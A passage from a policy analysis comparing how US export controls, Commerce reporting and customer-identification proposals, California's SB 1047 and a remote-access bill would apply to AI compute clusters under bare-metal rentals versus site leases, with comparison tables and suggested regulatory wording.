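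Datasection's cluster in Osaka falls outside the proposal, but under this rule the company needs a license to continue after February if the newspaper reports are right and the work isn't recommendation. The cluster reportedly has 5,000 B200 chips, each with a TPP of roughly 36,000, for a total of about 180 million. Tencent would exceed the threshold by using even a tenth of them. The reported middleman makes no difference because the rule covers indirect access, and the rule applies to American chips even inside servers built by a foreign manufacturer. The threat of export restrictions is serious for Datasection because it wants thousands more Nvidia chips for Sydney.

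The rule also requires data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. In effect, this imposes a customer check on foreign operators, which the proposal can't do. The rule also handles corporate ownership better because it directly addresses where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the proposal covers only individual owners.

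But it is a narrower check in other ways. Once an operator establishes that its customer is French and has no Chinese owners, the check is complete. The operator doesn't have to collect the long list of details that the proposal would require.

### Machines that belong to the lab

Under the site lease, the Chinese lab already owns the chips and the landlord supplies power and a building, so it's less clear that the data center "provides" computing to the lab. The more natural reading is that the computing comes from the lab's own servers, though one could argue that the landlord provides indirect access, because the servers are useless without power and a building.

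The lab needs a license anyway, because since 17 November 2023 export rules have required one for advanced chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, even when the chips are shipped elsewhere. Some exporters began to doubt this after BIS stopped enforcing other chip rules in 2025, but guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it applies to foreign subsidiaries wherever they are, so a Chinese lab can't avoid it by having a Norwegian subsidiary buy the servers. Leasing the servers doesn't avoid it either, because the leasing company is still sending the chips to a Chinese-owned company.

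Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advised exporters to identify the buyer's parent company before shipping. Having the machines' supplier do this check is sensible when the landlord doesn't provide computing.

For sites already running, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that, until further notice, "bona fide operators of data centers" need not stop using or servicing their chips if they otherwise follow the export rules. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance doesn't define the phrase. On a leased site, it could mean the landlord, which operates the building, or the tenant, which operates the computers, or both.

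### The same contracts in different countries

Commerce's summary of the November rule refers to "overseas" data centers, but its fuller description includes data centers "wherever located". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) interprets the requirement as covering data centers anywhere. The narrower "overseas" reading seems right for a data hall in Texas, because the license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and an American manufacturer's delivery of servers to Texas is none of these.

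The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because Commerce sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, subject to monthly reports.

The table shows whether anyone needs an export license. In the rentals, the machines belong to a local company that is not part of an American group.

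| Lab and site | Bare-metal rental | Site lease with the lab's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab, Texas | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chinese lab, Norway | Yes, under the November rule | Yes, under the 2023 requirement |
| French lab, Norway | No | No |
| French lab, Singapore | Yes, because of the country | Yes, because of the country |
| American lab, Singapore | Unclear | No, but someone files reports |

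It is unclear whether the exemption covers the American lab's rental in Singapore, because the local operator receives the chips and the lab only uses them remotely. Morrison Foerster says the exemption covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". If a remote tenant that has the whole hall counts as an end user, the exemption applies. But the lab might never send anyone to Singapore, so an operator could hardly risk building a hall without asking BIS first.

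The Singaporean company that buys 4,000 servers and rents them all to one lab would have had no duties under the proposal, but it now needs a license to import the chips.

The Texas row is more worrying because the proposal doesn't cover a foreign lab that installs its own servers in a rented American data hall, and the export rule probably doesn't cover a Chinese lab that does this either. The lab would still need a supplier willing to sell it 32,000 chips. Suppliers might well refuse, but that would be a business decision rather than a result of either rule.

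The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) makes checks on remote users a condition of licenses to send certain chips to China and Macau. Because the duty comes with the license, Commerce doesn't need to decide whether the buyer's service is IaaS. This approach wouldn't work for a cluster in Texas, where nobody needs a license to install the chips.

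### Reporting whoever has the cluster

In September 2024, Commerce proposed that American companies report large clusters and large training runs to it every quarter. The proposal would cover clusters whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and have a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A company would have to report if it was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" such a cluster, or planned to within six months.

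The 4,000-server hall has about a third of that capacity, so this comparison assumes a hall four times as large. Under the bare-metal rental, the operator has acquired the cluster and would report it. The lab might also have to report if exclusive remote use for six years counts as possession. Under the site lease, the lab owns the machines and would report them. Under an equipment lease, the leasing company acquires the machines and the lab takes possession of them, so both would probably report.

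A rule based on possession is therefore hard to avoid by rearranging contracts. It covers even a lab that owns everything, including the building and the machines. A customer identification rule would not apply to that lab because there is no provider or customer. A landlord that possesses only the building can fall outside the possession rule.

The government would get different information, though, because the AI order behind this proposal required reports of each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Commerce would learn about the hardware but not necessarily who had rented it. The duty also applied only to US persons, so a French company with no American subsidiary that put its own machines in a Texas data center would probably not have had to report them.

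Commerce does not appear to have finalized this proposal, which was meant to carry out the now-revoked AI order. Unlike the customer rule, the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about the industries that national defense depends on. The Act applies without a new presidential order, but someone in the administration would have to want the reports.

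### Checks by whoever operates it

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required any person that "operates a computing cluster" to run checks on customers. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people use them, an objection that has little to do with customer checks. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed a year later, left the checks out.

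A cluster, in the bill, was a set of machines that could train AI, with connections above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train one of the very large models that the bill covered, the operator would have to:

- get the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
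- keep the IP addresses the customer used, with the time of each access
- be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

These duties applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. For dedicated clusters, this is the biggest difference from the proposal, which covers almost nothing about an American lab with American owners.

Under the bare-metal rental in the larger hall, the operator would have had to do all of this. Under the site lease, the lab operates the cluster instead of the landlord, and it has no customer to check. Nobody would have had to identify the lab, although the bill's separate safety duties for model developers would still have applied to it.

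SB 1047's term "operates" works better than the proposed rule's "offers an IaaS product" when a lab splits its contracts, as Anthropic does at Lake Mariner. SB 1047's test would have depended only on who operates the machines. If Fluidstack operates them, it would have a customer under that test, regardless of who owns the chips.

The bill didn't define "operates", and several companies could be said to operate the same site, as SB Energy and OpenAI arguably do in Ohio. A maintenance firm that replaces boards under the lab's instructions might operate the cluster in the engineering sense but not the legal one. A definition based on who controls access to the machines, or who can turn them off, would have helped. The shutdown duty suggests that the drafters had roughly this in mind.

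### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, takes a more direct approach. It would amend the 2018 export control law to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. The November rule relies on exports and transfers, as one would expect if Commerce still lacked clear power to regulate access itself.

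With that power, Commerce could restrict a Chinese lab's use of machines in Texas even though no chip leaves the country. It might not matter who owns the machines, because a lab that logs in from Beijing to its own servers in Texas is also using them remotely. That could close the gap in the first row of the table. But the bill wouldn't by itself create a customer identification program. Commerce would have to write the rules and decide whether they imposed any duties on the landlord, the lab's network provider or the lab itself. A lab might also be able to avoid the restriction by sending its engineers to work at the site.

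| Starting point | Bare-metal rental | Site lease | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (the proposal) | Operator runs checks | No duty | Hardware that the lab runs itself |
| Chip (November 2026 rule and earlier controls) | License for some labs and countries | License for some labs and countries | Clusters in the United States |
| Possession (September 2024 proposal) | Operator reports | Lab reports | Who the customer is |
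| Operation (SB 1047) | Operator checks every large customer | No customer to check | A lab that operates its own cluster |
| Remote access (the pending bill) | Commerce could restrict it | Commerce probably could too | Work done at the site |

### Wording that would cover leases

If Commerce wanted identity checks for leases too, it could borrow from each of these texts. Covering equipment leases would take only a small change: the definition of an IaaS product could include "computing hardware above a stated capacity, supplied for another person's use, whoever maintains it". Equipment leases already meet the four conditions read literally, so Commerce could plausibly make this change under the 2021 order. The capacity threshold would exclude leased laptops.

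A site lease needs a new category, because a building can't reasonably be read as a computing resource. A rule could define a "cluster host" as anyone who supplies space or power for a cluster above the limit, and require the host to identify whoever controls the machines. The 2021 order is about infrastructure products, so this would probably require a new order or an act of Congress. Either change would surprise companies that had no reason to comment in 2024, so Commerce should expect to take comments again before finalizing it.

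Landlords know how much power they supply, but they would fairly object that they don't know what their tenants' machines can do. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 4,000 servers need about 40 megawatts before cooling. Landlords could easily apply a limit in megawatts, but it would also cover Bitcoin miners and ordinary storage. They could ask large tenants to declare whether they have an AI cluster, and rely on the answer unless they had reason to doubt it.

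A different problem with a fixed computing limit is that it covers smaller clusters as chips improve. The export rule's 12 million TPP equals 750 H100s but only about 330 B200s. Over a six-year contract, a limit that at first covered a few large sites could come to cover a university's cluster. Commerce would have to revise the limit regularly, and it never set the proposal's technical conditions.

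The most practical objection is duplication. At Abilene, a rule covering everyone who supplies buildings or machines could require the site's owners to check Oracle and Oracle to check OpenAI. If the owners also had to identify the lab behind Oracle, two companies would be collecting the same information. Commerce could avoid this by limiting the duty to the company that deals directly with the lab. The duty would still fall on AI XPV Platform, which may have no staff to run an identification program. It could pay another company to run one, and the cost of checking a single customer would be trivial next to $34.5 billion of debt.

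Some of this breadth would add little, since OpenAI's landlord already knows who OpenAI is. The checks would be useful mainly for an unfamiliar tenant, such as a new Delaware company with a foreign parent and a large order of chips. For that tenant, it may be better to require the check from whoever sells or leases it the machines. Chip suppliers already have to investigate buyers' parent companies before exporting, and extending that requirement to large deliveries within the United States would cover site leases without involving the landlord. This approach would miss machines resold later unless the duty applied to each resale, and Commerce would need authority over domestic sales that neither the 2021 order nor the export rules clearly give it.
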